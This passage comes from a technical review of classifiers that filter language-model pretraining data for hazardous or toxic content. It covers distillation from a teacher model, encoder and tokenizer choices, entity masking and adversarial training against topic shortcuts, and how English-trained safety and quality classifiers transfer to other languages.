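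3. They had Llama 3.1 label 2 million passages from 13 collections of books and newspapers.
4. They trained the student on about 641,000 of these, half of them passages with some toxicity, since most of the 2 million had none.

The student is a small encoder, DeBERTa-v3-small, with a separate final layer for each kind of content. Severe cases are rare, so Arnett and colleagues adjusted the weight of each score during training according to how often the student got it wrong:

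w_i = C · log(1 + E_i) / Σ log(1 + E_k), summed over the scores k

Here C = 4 is the number of possible scores, and E_i is the number of false positives and false negatives for score i. The logarithm keeps one very common error from dominating the rest.

On 133,000 held-out passages, Celadon's accuracy ranged from 80% for violence to 98.5% for ability. But about 97.9% of the training passages had a score of 0 for ability, so a classifier that always answered 0 would do almost as well on a test set with the same mix. Arnett and colleagues call their ordinary accuracy figures misleading for this reason and also report a weighted accuracy, which allows for the rarity of high scores and is between 70% and 75% for all five kinds of content.

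Those figures measure agreement with Llama 3.1. Arnett and colleagues found that all the models they tried, including Llama 3.1, were very sensitive to any description of violent events, a fault they had also found in the web-trained classifier. A student model that copies Llama 3.1 will copy this fault too, without lowering its test score. The whole procedure used at most 15 human-scored texts, too few to show how much closer Celadon comes to human judgment than the classifier it replaced.

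Celadon also does a different job from a hazard filter. When it gives a passage a high total score, Llama 3.1 rereads the passage and writes a content warning or a milder version. A false alarm therefore wastes some computing time but doesn't remove the text. When Celadon makes a mistake, it tends to score a passage one step too low, which Arnett and colleagues welcome because they want to preserve the archive. In a hazard filter, the same tendency would let more dangerous documents into the corpus.

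In their later description, Langlais and colleagues warn that Celadon is suited to historical language, scanning errors and text in several languages, and may not work on web text without adaptation. They do not report a test of this, but the warning is reasonable. The web-trained classifier did badly on old newspapers, and there is no reason to expect moving from historical text to web text to work better.

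*Pile of Law* (2022) reports that toxicity filters often disagree about legal text, and that adding context to a quotation lowered its toxicity score by 55 to 57 percentage points. A filter for whole documents could remove *Loving*, the 1967 court decision that struck down bans on interracial marriage, because it discusses racist laws in order to reject them. The same filter could keep *Dred Scott*, which denied citizenship to Black Americans in 1857, because it is politely worded. A hazard filter could similarly remove a safety report that names a dangerous method only to warn against it.

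### Choosing a remedy

A developer who finds that a student does badly on some genre can add labeled documents from that genre to the common sample, train a separate classifier for it, or use routing, in which a document's source determines which filters or thresholds are applied to it. O'Brien et al., Arnett et al. and Tan et al. each provide evidence on part of this choice, but none compared all three remedies on the same text.

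Adding labels from each source is the simplest option, and it lets the student use what it has learned from one genre on another. The danger is that the student learns to recognise the sources instead of the hazard. Tan and colleagues give a condition that rules this out:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Among documents with the same label Y, the score f(X) should not depend on the source Z. If this condition holds, the student has the same recall and false-positive rate on papers, patents and forum posts at any given threshold. A developer can check this with a labelled test set from each source. The method requires the source of each training document, but the trained student can score new documents without it.

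A separate classifier can fit its genre more closely, but it needs enough hazardous examples from that genre. O'Brien and colleagues' mix contains 2.5 million StackExchange posts. If one in 10,000 were hazardous (again an invented rate), there would be about 250 hazardous posts, and finding them all would mean labelling every post. The only hazardous examples available to train a forum classifier would be these and synthetic posts. Celadon was feasible because Arnett and colleagues had millions of passages and were looking for something much more common. Separate classifiers therefore make most sense for large archives whose text is very different from everything else, such as scanned newspapers.

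Routing is already common for other kinds of filter. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes separate settings for each source. Filters for language, quality, length and toxicity removed 87% of its openly licensed web pages. The developers set no quality or toxicity filter for the patent office's documents, and lost 16% of them. Patents contain little abuse, so it is sensible to exempt them from a toxicity filter, but they should still go through a hazard filter.

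O'Brien and colleagues came closest to a measured comparison of routing for hazard in an experiment that varied the filter by stage of training. The first stage used only DCLM web pages, and the last used all eight collections. They scored each finished model on four tests of general ability and on questions about biological risk. On the risk questions, a lower score is better and guessing gives about 25%.

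| Filter in the first stage | Filter in the last stage | Biological risk | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List only | List only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List only | List and student | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| List and student | List and student | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| List and student | List only | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The choice of filter for each stage changed the risk score by about one point, so a developer could use the gentler filter on the mixed collections with little loss of protection. The gains in general ability are less certain. Most of the rise in the third row comes from one test, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and that model even beat the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues had also replaced the removed documents with others that the list had flagged but the student had cleared, which changed the training data. The risk questions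 are based on research papers, so the scores would barely reflect knowledge of a dangerous method that appeared only in a forum post or a patent.

Routing also depends on knowing a document's genre, which may not be clear from its source. Curated corpora record where each document came from, but a web crawl mixes genres, and many of the documents that the filters removed from DCLM were scientific papers. Routing by source would send those papers to the filter for web pages. To route by genre instead, a developer would need another classifier, and its mistakes would send documents to the wrong filter.

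## Specialist vocabulary

Technical terms in papers, patents and forum posts can cause two kinds of error in a student. It may split a rare term into fragments that seldom appeared together in its encoder's training data, represent the term poorly, and give a hazardous passage too low a score. It may also learn that a familiar term, such as the name of a virus, appears mostly in hazardous documents, and give too high a score to a harmless passage that mentions it.

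### From sentence to score

A harmless sentence from a clinical report can show where both errors arise: "The virus caused nephropathy in two patients." Nephropathy is kidney disease.

First, a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It has a fixed vocabulary, keeps common words whole and splits other words into shorter pieces. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, show that the tokenizer of BERT, an early general-purpose encoder, splits "nephropathy" into ne-ph-rop-athy. PubMedBERT, a biomedical encoder, has the whole word in its vocabulary. BERT would therefore receive the sentence as eleven tokens, counting the full stop, and PubMedBERT as eight.

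The encoder then looks up a list of numbers for each token. At first, "virus" has the same numbers as it would in a sentence about computers. Each layer of the encoder then adjusts every token's numbers based on the other tokens. The word "patients" moves "virus" towards its medical sense, and the four fragments come to represent one disease, provided they appeared together often enough in the encoder's training data. Finally, the encoder reduces the sentence to a single list, h(x).

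The last layer computes w · h(x) + b and turns the result into a score. Suppose each part of the sentence adds a separate amount, although real encoders mix the effects of words. The constant b is −5, "virus" adds 3, "in two patients" subtracts 1 because it is typical of case reports, and "nephropathy" adds nothing. The total is −3, which gives a score of 0.05. If the student used "virus" as a shortcut, so that the word added 7, the total would be 1 and the score 0.73. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the developer would then remove the sentence.

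A rare hazardous term causes the opposite error, a score that is too low. If the term adds 6, as it should, an otherwise neutral passage scores 0.73. If the encoder gets little meaning from the term's fragments and the term adds only 1, the passage scores 0.02. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105 would still catch that passage, but it would also remove the sentence about the two patients, even if the student had learned no shortcut.

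### Rare terms in fragments

Splitting a word badly does less harm than one might expect. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured how well tokenizers divide biomedical words into meaningful parts, such as nephr-o-pathy. On a scale where 100 means full agreement with human annotators, BERT's tokenizer scored 16.2 and PubMedBERT's scored 19.2. A tokenizer they built from the words in a large medical database scored 48.5.

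To see whether this mattered, they pretrained two encoders on the same 4 billion words of biomedical text, one with PubMedBERT's tokenizer and one with their own. The two were about equally good at finding the names of diseases, chemicals and genes. Even when the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on just 500 or 1,000 examples, the better tokenizer brought only small, inconsistent gains. A small case study suggested that the later layers of an encoder largely make up for badly split words.

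Both encoders were trained on billions of words of biomedical text, however, so most of the test terms had probably appeared many times in their training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rare terms. A better tokenizer might not help with those either, because an encoder can learn little about a word that appears only a few times in its training data, even if the word is kept whole. For a hazard classifier, the rarity of a term is probably a bigger problem than how the tokenizer splits it.

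How well the student handles rare terms also depends on how the developer trains it. If the developer adjusts every weight, the encoder can learn more about a rare term, as long as the term occurs in the labelled sample. If the developer fits only the last layer, as Rathi and Radford did, the student relies on the encoder's existing representation of the term. Most hazardous documents contain other clues, so the student can often miss one term and still classify the document correctly. The risk of error is greatest for short passages in which the only clue is one unusual name.

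### Familiar terms as shortcuts

Keyword lists are the simplest example of the opposite error, because they ignore context. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 English terms for finding text about cybersecurity. The developers found that a few terms caused many of the false alarms because they were too general and had other meanings. They left out 17 terms, about 2% of the list, when deciding whether a text had enough matches.

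The biology list of O'Brien and colleagues also contains terms with many harmless uses. A random sample of 100 terms from it includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells", "Taq DNA polymerase" (an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA) and the brand name of a DNA extraction kit. The researchers required at least 40% of a term's occurrences to be in hazardous papers. They had several times as many harmless papers as hazardous ones, so a term that just met this minimum is about two and a half times as common in a hazardous paper as in a harmless one. If one document in 1,000 were hazardous, finding such a term in a document would raise the chance that it is hazardous to only about one in 400.

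A student can learn the same weak associations and give them too much weight. The best protection is a labelled sample with many harmless documents that contain the alarming terms. O'Brien and colleagues got such documents as a by-product of their keyword gate. Every web page they labelled had passed the gate, yet the teacher judged nearly nine in ten harmless, so a student that flagged pages for these terms alone would have been wrong about most of them.

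The meaning of a term can also depend on context. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may be a term from virology or from computer security, and that only the surrounding words show which. They therefore used encoders that use the text on both sides of each token. They also wanted their token classifier to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not just the medical noun.

Single terms are a poor guide to a document's subject. In FineWeb-Edu, the web corpus they filtered, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but their document classifier judged only 18% to be medical. Removing every document with a medical token would therefore remove more than four times as many documents as removing only those the classifier judged medical.

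### Which encoder copes best

The most detailed comparison of encoders on technical text comes from Rathi and Radford, who used medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazards. Their token classifiers decide whether each token is medical. Rathi and Radford derived the labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

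Rathi and Radford trained each classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from their mix of about 75% papers and books and 25% web pages. They tested it on a validation set with the same mix and on a test set containing only FineWeb-Edu web pages.

| Encoder | F1, mixed validation set | F1, web-only test set |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, general-purpose | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small encoder pretrained on FineWeb-Edu | 0.808 | 0.834 |
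| Two-directional encoder pretrained on FineWeb-Edu | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the pretraining text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, enlarged from 61 to 113 million parameters | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same, enlarged to 224 million parameters | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The encoder in the second row has 65 million parameters and was trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. Each two-directional encoder is a pair of models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and the classifier uses both outputs.

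Rathi and Radford conclude that small encoders made for the task beat large general ones, and that pretraining on text from the domain helps. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Adding PubMed text barely changed F1, raising it by 0.004 on the validation set and lowering it by 0.003 on the test set. Switching to the bidirectional design and enlarging the encoder each brought much larger gains.

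"Small" also needs a qualification. The paper counts the first pair as two models of 61 million parameters each, or 122 million in total. If it counts the later pairs the same way, the final encoder has about 448 million parameters, more than ModernBERT-large's 395 million.

PubMed text may have added so little because FineWeb-Edu already contains a lot of medical text. Pretraining on it exposes an encoder to most common medical terms, even with the general-purpose tokenizer that Rathi and Radford used. Hazardous subjects are much rarer on the web, so extra pretraining on specialist papers might help a hazard classifier more than PubMed text helped here. No one appears to have published that comparison.

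Every classifier in the table scored higher on the web-only set, although most of the labelled documents were papers and books. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford trained on the final encoder also scored higher on web pages, with an F1 score of 0.941 compared with 0.922 on the mixed set. A quarter of the sample was web pages, so these results do not show that a student trained on papers alone would do well on the web. The web pages may also have been easier to classify. If F1 scores averaged in proportion to the mix, the best token classifier, which scored 0.856 on the mixed set and 0.894 on web pages, would score about 0.84 on papers and books.

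Another medical classifier also scored lower on technical pages. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of web text for pretraining medical encoders, used a classifier to sort health-related pages by type of content. The classifier's F1 score was 0.79 for patient education and lifestyle, but 0.70 for biomedical science, 0.63 for clinical cases and 0.61 for clinical guidelines. Part of the gap may be due to class size, since patient education was a much larger class than the other three, but occupational health and safety scored 0.77 despite being about as rare as biomedical science.

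O'Brien and colleagues found that ModernBERT worked better for their hazard classifier than BERT or SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers. They attribute this to ModernBERT's ability to read 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for the older encoders, but give no scores. Rathi and Radford also report that ModernBERT-large did better than SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, a biomedical encoder, but they don't give scores either.

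The longer context plausibly helps in judging a whole paper, where the dangerous detail may come thousands of tokens after the start. It is less likely to explain Rathi and Radford's result, because a few sentences are usually enough to decide whether a token is medical. Their own encoders read only 1,024 tokens at a time and still beat ModernBERT on this task. SciBERT is also older and smaller than ModernBERT-large, and either difference could have outweighed its scientific pretraining.

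Neither comparison shows that domain-specific pretraining is useless, because that would require pretraining two encoders of the same design and size on different text. Only Rathi and Radford's PubMed experiment comes close to doing this. In a summary of earlier work on biomedical language models, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report that pretraining from scratch on biomedical text brings small but measurable gains. *Where Does the Signal Live?* found that no single choice of web data was best for every medical task.

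A developer therefore has little reason to prefer an old encoder just because it is described as "scientific" or "biomedical". A modern general-purpose encoder is a reasonable starting point. The ranking might also change with the training method, since Rathi and Radford froze ModernBERT's weights, whereas O'Brien and colleagues adjusted all of them.

### Training a classifier to ignore topics

A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and try to stop the student from relying on familiar names. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. Its classifier labels articles by how the study was done, for instance as a randomised trial or a case report. The disease or drug under study should not affect most of these labels, but the classifier had learned to rely on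 disease and drug names. It missed one randomised trial of anaesthetics for eye surgery, even though the abstract contained the words "prospective" and "randomized".

To measure the problem, Ming and colleagues altered the 33,205 articles in their test set. They replaced every name of a disease, drug, body part, gene, place or bodily function with another of the same type, then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped some words. In one example, "colorectal cancer" became a late-stage cancer of the bladder. The study was still a case-control study, so the correct label did not change.

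The first remedy is entity masking. Ming and colleagues replaced each such name in half of the training articles with a marker for its type, and left the other half unchanged. Every drug became the same "chemical" marker and every disease the same "disorder" marker, so the classifier could learn nothing from the particular names in the masked articles.

Domain-adversarial training, the second remedy, leaves the text alone and changes what the encoder learns. The researchers added a second classifier that tries to predict an article's topics from the encoder's output. The topics were 53 common subject headings, such as "Animals" and "Cardiovascular Diseases". The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

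L_total = L_task + λ(p) · L_domain

L_task measures errors in predicting the study labels, and L_domain measures errors in predicting the topics. The topic classifier is trained as usual to minimise L_domain. A gradient reversal layer between the topic classifier and the encoder flips the sign of the correction that training sends back to the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to make the topic classifier fail, as if it were minimising L_task − λ(p) · L_domain. If it succeeds, its output contains little information about the topic that the main classifier could wrongly rely on.

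The weight λ grows during training:

λ(p) = λ_max · (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

Here p is the fraction of the maximum training time that has passed, and λ_max was 0.5. The weight rises from 0 to 0.23 after a tenth of that time and to 0.49 halfway through, so the encoder can learn something about the main task before the pressure to hide topics becomes strong.

| Training method | F1, original text | F1, altered text | Recall, altered text | Correct labels lost after alteration |
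|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 0.513 | 25.4% |
| Entity masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 0.562 | 20.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 0.533 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 0.575 | 19.9% |

Masking accounts for nearly all the gain on altered text, although Ming and colleagues describe masking and adversarial training as complementary. Adversarial training alone raised F1 on altered text by only 0.003, with higher recall but lower precision, and its gain on the original text was equally small. The published confidence intervals reflect random variation in the choice of test articles but not differences between training runs, which could be as large as these gains.

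When the researchers masked the names in every training article instead of only some, F1 fell to 0.661 on the original text and 0.591 on the altered text. Even the best method recovered only about a third of the loss caused by the alterations. The alterations were deliberately extreme, however, and some of the altered sentences are hard to read.

### When the name is the evidence

Both methods assume that names don't affect the correct label. That is mostly true for study designs, but in a hazard classifier the name can determine the label. Instructions for growing a microbe may be routine for baker's yeast and dangerous for a pathogen, even though the two texts are otherwise nearly identical.

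Suppose a labelled sample contains ten harmless protocols of this kind for every hazardous one, all identical apart from the names. Once the developer masks the names, the student is trained on eleven copies of the same document, one labelled hazardous and ten harmless. The best it can do is to score them all 1/11, or about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.5 it would miss the hazardous protocol, and at 0.0105 it would flag all eleven. Masking the names in only half of the documents, as Ming and colleagues did, would let the student learn from the names in the rest, but the masked half would still train it to give names less weight.

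Ming and colleagues saw this kind of damage even in their own task. One article, on a randomised trial in pigs, belonged in a separate class for veterinary trials. The ordinary classifier labelled it correctly with a score of 0.559. After training with both methods, the score fell to 0.495 and the classifier missed it, because the training had treated animals as a topic to ignore. Losses were also large for case reports when the researchers altered the text. A phrase such as "a 45-year-old man" is good evidence that an article describes a single patient, even though it looks like a detail of the subject matter.

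Their test also needs changing before a developer can use it on a hazard classifier. Replacing a dangerous virus with a harmless one may change the correct label, so a classifier that changed its answer could be right. Replacing a name with a synonym avoids this problem because the hazard stays the same. Synonyms harmed performance less than new names did in Ming and colleagues' experiments, so the synonym test will probably reveal smaller weaknesses.

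More selective masking might work. A developer could mask places, institutions, journals and common laboratory supplies, such as the DNA kit on O'Brien and colleagues' list, and leave the names of organisms, toxins and techniques unmasked. This would remove some shortcuts with little downside, but it would not stop false alarms caused by the name of a dangerous virus in a harmless text.

Domain-adversarial training raises a similar difficulty. Ming and colleagues left out subject headings that overlapped with their study labels, so that the encoder would not learn to remove information the main classifier needed. The developer of a hazard classifier would have to leave out viruses, toxins and much of microbiology, the subjects most likely to cause false alarms.

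The developer could instead train the encoder to hide a document's source, such as a journal archive or a forum. But if papers are hazardous more often than forum posts, an encoder that makes the two look alike overall will also hide some real differences in hazard. Balancing the sample by source avoids this and was also more effective in Tan and colleagues' comparison of 17 methods.

The safer remedy for alarming names is to add harmless documents that contain them, such as news reports, histories of disease and vaccination advice, or to add pairs of texts that share this vocabulary but differ in hazard. The student can then learn that the name matters in combination with a usable method. Harmless documents are easier to find than hazardous ones, but someone still has to check their labels, because a teacher that reacts to the same names will mark many of these documents as hazardous.

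## English-trained classifiers on other languages

A student trained on English labels will still score a page in Russian or Thai, because its encoder turns any text into numbers. Whether the score reflects hazard depends largely on which languages the encoder's pretraining data included. No one appears to have published error rates for a hazard classifier on text outside English. The evidence consists of one remark about a hazard filter, tests of a classifier for unsafe prompts, and tests of classifiers for text quality.

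### An English encoder

An English tokenizer has few whole Russian words in its vocabulary, so it splits a Russian sentence into letters or smaller pieces. These sequences rarely appeared in the encoder's training data, and the encoder represents them poorly. The list of numbers it outputs, h(x), falls in a region that contained none of the labelled documents used to fit the student.

Low scores on non-English pages may reflect the language more than the content. Suppose the encoder gives all Russian pages similar numbers, so that w · h(x) + b lies between −5.2 and −4.8 whatever the subject. The scores then run from 0.005 to 0.008, and a filter with the threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would keep every page. If the range were −4.4 to −4.0, the scores would run from 0.012 to 0.018 and the same filter would remove every page. In both cases, the developer could easily mistake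 the low scores for confident judgments.

French and Spanish should cause less trouble because they share an alphabet and much technical vocabulary with English, such as the word "virus". But a student that recognises a few shared words and little of the sentence around them is not much better than a keyword list.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that translation exercises caused some of their filter's false alarms, because they had trained the student only on English text. Flan, the collection of instructions with answers, contains many such exercises. One document that the filter removed asked for French versions of English sentences about vector graphics, drought monitoring and the source of an official report.

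They did not test this conjecture. They could have compared the removal rate for translation exercises with the rate for the rest of Flan, or scored the English half of each exercise separately. The exercise must have matched two terms on the English keyword list before it reached the student, perhaps through an abbreviation or a French word spelled like an English one.

### How a decision can carry over

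A multilingual encoder can help with this problem. XLM-R, used for most of the results below, learned to predict hidden words in text from 100 languages, with one set of weights and one vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. Such training tends to give words with similar meanings similar numbers, even across languages. If a sentence and its translation have similar enough numbers, a classifier trained on English will give both the same label.

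To state the condition exactly, let T(x) be a faithful translation of an English document x, and let t be the threshold. The student flags x when

w · h(x) + b ≥ τ, where τ = ln(t / (1 − t))

Translation moves the document's representation by δ(x) = h(T(x)) − h(x). The student is certain to make the same decision about both versions if

|w · δ(x)| < |w · h(x) + b − τ|

The left side is how much translation changes the input to σ, and the right side is how far that input was from the threshold before translation. The condition holds for most documents if h(T(x)) ≈ h(x), but it can also hold when the two differ a lot in directions orthogonal to w.

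The threshold determines how far a document's score can shift before its classification changes. A hazardous English document that scores 0.9 is 2.2 log-odds units above a threshold of 0.5 and 6.7 above a threshold of 0.0105. A harmless one that scores 0.002 is 6.2 units below 0.5 but only 1.7 below 0.0105. With the lower threshold, a language that lowered every score by two units would not reduce recall on clear cases, but one that raised every score by two would cause many false alarms.

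XLM-R places translations of the same text at different points. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) translated one set of unsafe prompts into 100 languages, averaged XLM-R's output for each language, and clustered the averages into eight groups. Every average covered the same prompts, so the distances between them must come from the languages and from translation errors. Most groups follow language family or region. For example, one group contains Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala, and another contains Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

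These distances harm a classifier only to the extent that they lie along w. If a language shifts all documents by the same amount along w, their order stays the same and a separate threshold for that language would correct for the shift, but no single threshold can do so if some documents shift much more than others.

### The script shortcut

The student can also easily learn to associate a page's language with hazard. If most non-Latin text in the labelled sample is hazardous, the student can give a higher score to any page in a non-Latin script, whatever the page is about.

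Suppose 80% of the non-Latin documents in a sample are hazardous, compared with 10% of the Latin ones. The odds of hazard are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, a ratio of 36. A student that gave script its full weight would multiply a document's odds by 36 if it were in Cyrillic. A Russian recipe that would otherwise score 0.002 would score 0.067. The developer would keep the recipe at a threshold of 0.5 but remove it at 0.0105.

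A hazard sample could easily acquire this pattern. An English keyword list selects a Russian page mainly when the page contains technical names in Latin letters, which favours specialist papers over ordinary web pages. A developer might also add translations of the hazardous documents but not the harmless ones. The opposite pattern is just as possible, because a random sample of pages in a less common language may contain no hazardous pages, and the student could then learn to treat the script as a sign of safety.

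Bansal and Mishra translated the same labelled English prompts into every training language, so the share of unsafe prompts was practically the same in each script. This kept their classifier from learning to use the script as a shortcut for predicting whether a prompt is unsafe. Most of their main test sets would not have exposed this shortcut, because four of the six contain only unsafe prompts. A classifier that flagged every Thai sentence would get a perfect score on the Thai versions of those four. Reusing the translated sets as training data would create the shortcut.

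### A safety classifier on languages it was not trained on

The CREST classifier sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. To train it, Bansal and Mishra chose 13 widely used languages, one or two from each of eight language groups: Spanish, English, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. They machine-translated about 30,000 human-labelled English examples from the Aegis 2.0 dataset into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned every weight of XLM-R. The two versions of the classifier have 279 million and 560 million parameters.

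They then tested it on machine-translated prompts in 11 languages absent from its training data: Galician, Icelandic, Afrikaans, Slovenian, Sinhala, Thai, Marathi, Pashto, Javanese, Hausa and Georgian. The larger classifier's average F1 over the six test sets was 0.863 in English and between 0.826 and 0.863 in the other languages. Transfer looks almost complete on average, but it differs between test sets with harmless prompts and those without. The first column below averages the four sets that contain only unsafe prompts.

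| Language of the prompts | F1, four unsafe-only sets | F1, Aegis 2.0 | F1, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.781 |
| Slovenian | 0.898 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Marathi | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.734 |
| Icelandic | 0.859 | 0.780 | 0.744 |
| Hausa | 0.884 | 0.783 | 0.715 |
| Thai | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.686 |
| Average of all 11 unseen languages | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.737 |

When every prompt is unsafe, precision is always 100%, so F1 depends only on recall. An F1 of 0.887 corresponds to recall of about 80%. Recall in the unseen languages was therefore almost the same as in English. On the two sets that also contain harmless prompts, F1 fell by about four points. The most likely reason is that the classifier raised more false alarms in the unseen languages, although Bansal and Mishra do not report precision.

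The contrast was clearest in Thai, where recall on the unsafe-only sets was slightly higher than in English but F1 on JBB-Behaviors fell by more than nine points. If half the prompts in that set are harmful, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.667. The larger CREST model scored 0.686 in Thai and the smaller one 0.624. This pattern cannot come from the models learning to associate a script with a label, because the training data contained no Thai and was balanced in every other script. Translation errors may have blurred the difference between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

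Bansal and Mishra also tested how much the choice of training language matters. They trained one classifier on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, then tested each on six languages from the Indian group and six from the East and Southeast Asian group. On the Indian languages, average F1 was 0.863 after training on Hindi and 0.827 after training on Chinese. On the East and Southeast Asian languages, it was 0.858 after training on Chinese and 0.851 after training on Hindi. Training on the related language therefore raised average F1 by 0.036 in the Indian group but by only 0.007 in the other.

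Training on both languages raised the averages to 0.876 and 0.874, but all of this gain came from the unsafe-only sets. On JBB-Behaviors, the combined classifier did worse than either of the others in both groups of languages. It may therefore simply have flagged more inputs.

A classifier trained on Hindi did nearly as well on Assamese, which has a different script, as one trained on Assamese (0.839 and 0.847). On Sindhi, the Hindi classifier did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi (0.861 and 0.856). These comparisons suggest that labels in a large language can substitute for labels in a small related one, but the scores do not separate recall from false alarms.

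It is less clear that clustering was a good way to choose the 13 languages, because the paper includes no classifier trained on 13 randomly chosen languages for comparison. The researchers also give "maximal inertia" as their reason for using eight groups, but inertia measures the spread within groups and is always greatest with a single group. They did not train a classifier on English alone, so the results provide little evidence about how well a boundary learned only from English would transfer.

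Two other test sets used prompts about particular regions and cultures. On IndicSafe, a set of South Asian prompts that includes harmless ones, the larger classifier scored 0.818 on the original languages and 0.849 on English translations, a three-point loss close to that on Aegis 2.0. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local norms, the classifier missed about 60% of the questions, for an F1 of 0.568. Much of this is probably due to different ideas of what is harmful, which matter less for a laboratory protocol because it is about equally dangerous everywhere.

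Recall can hold up in languages that are in XLM-R's pretraining data but not in the labelled sample, which is useful for hazard filters. The size of the effect could be quite different for hazard filters than for classifiers of unsafe prompts. Unsafe prompts often contain common words for violence or sex, which appear many times in the pretraining data for most of XLM-R's languages. Texts on virology in Hausa or Sinhala will be far rarer in that data. However, scientists in many countries write the names of genes and microbes in Latin letters, which would give a student model a cue it had already learned from English.

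Bansal and Mishra also used only short texts, because they discarded any example longer than the 512 tokens XLM-R can read. A hazard filter built on XLM-R would have to cut most papers into chunks, and would need more chunks in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more tokens, such as Icelandic. If one false alarm were enough to remove a document, and each chunk had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the filter would remove a harmless four-chunk English document 3.9% of the time and its six-chunk translation 5.9% of the time, even if the encoder represented both languages equally well.

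### Quality classifiers across languages

Quality classifiers, like hazard filters, score whole web pages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) left XLM-R unchanged and trained a small network on its output. Their positive examples came from sources such as exam questions, chatbot instructions and Wikipedia-based answers. Their negative examples were random pages from FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus.

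To test transfer, classifiers trained on different language families ranked French web pages, and each ranking was compared with that of a classifier trained on French. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two classifiers put the pages in the same order. The second column is for classifiers trained with extra positive examples, mostly instructions, encyclopedic text and synthetic conversations.

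| Training languages | Original positives | Extended positives |
|---|---|---|
| Romance, including French | 0.893 | 0.781 |
| Uralic (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian) | 0.887 | 0.865 |
| Nordic (Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic) | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Germanic | 0.875 | 0.847 |
| Slavic | 0.839 | 0.744 |
| Indo-Aryan | 0.716 | 0.635 |
| Romance, without French | not reported | 0.714 |

The Nordic classifier ranked French pages in almost the same order as the French classifier did, without any French training examples. Turki and colleagues were surprised at how badly the Romance classifier did without French, and suggest that it learned the grammar of Spanish and Italian too closely. But they compare its correlation of 0.714 with the 0.893 achieved by a classifier trained on different positive examples. With the same extended positives, leaving out French lowered the correlation only from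 0.781 to 0.714, so the choice of examples mattered more here than the presence of French.

They also trained language models with 1 billion parameters on the French pages that each classifier preferred. Average accuracy on French tests was 39.5% without filtering, 40.9% with the French classifier, 40.6% with the Romance classifier, which was not trained on French, and 41.5% with the Nordic classifier. Retraining the French classifier on a different random sample lowered its result by 0.8 points, to 40.1%, so the Nordic classifier's 0.6-point lead could be due to chance. The experiment supports only the claim that the Nordic classifier did about as well as the French one.

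Classifiers that ranked pages well could still give them different scores. The top tenth of French pages began at a score of 0.045 with the French classifier and 0.027 with the Nordic one. This difference doesn't matter when the developer keeps a fixed share of pages, as Turki and colleagues did, but it matters for a hazard filter, which usually removes every page above a fixed score.

Training a classifier on pooled data from many languages, rather than on the target language alone, raised average accuracy from 37.5% to 38.6% in Spanish and from 41.9% to 42.4% in Chinese, but lowered it from 40.9% to 40.6% in French.

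Arabic is the language in which added data seemed to do harm. The results below are average accuracies on Arabic tests.

| How the Arabic pages were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 37.11% |
| Arabic classifier, original positives | 37.08% |
| The same, trained on a different random sample | 37.34% |
| Arabic classifier, extended positives | 37.03% |
| Pooled classifier, extended positives | 37.58% |
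| Pooled classifier, harder negatives | 36.99% |

Adding positive examples made the Arabic classifier worse by 0.05 points, much less than the 0.26-point difference between two random samples. The added examples were also in Arabic, so other languages did not cause the drop. Pooling the languages gave the best result in the table. Replacing the random negatives with fluent pages of middling quality helped in French and Spanish but lowered the Arabic result by 0.6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the Arabic classifiers hardly improved on no filtering.

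What exactly transfers between languages is uncertain. Turki and colleagues argue that a Nordic classifier cannot rely on surface patterns in French because the languages have no words or grammar in common. This overstates the difference, since they share an alphabet and many international words, such as "universitet" and "université". The researchers themselves say that they cannot rule out shared formatting as the explanation. Some of their examples point that way:

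- The Nordic classifier scored a French shop page with an empty cart and a list of brands at 0.0000, where the French classifier had given it 0.67.
- The Romance classifier without French gave 0.994 to a psalm with numbered verses, which the French classifier had scored at 0.0000.

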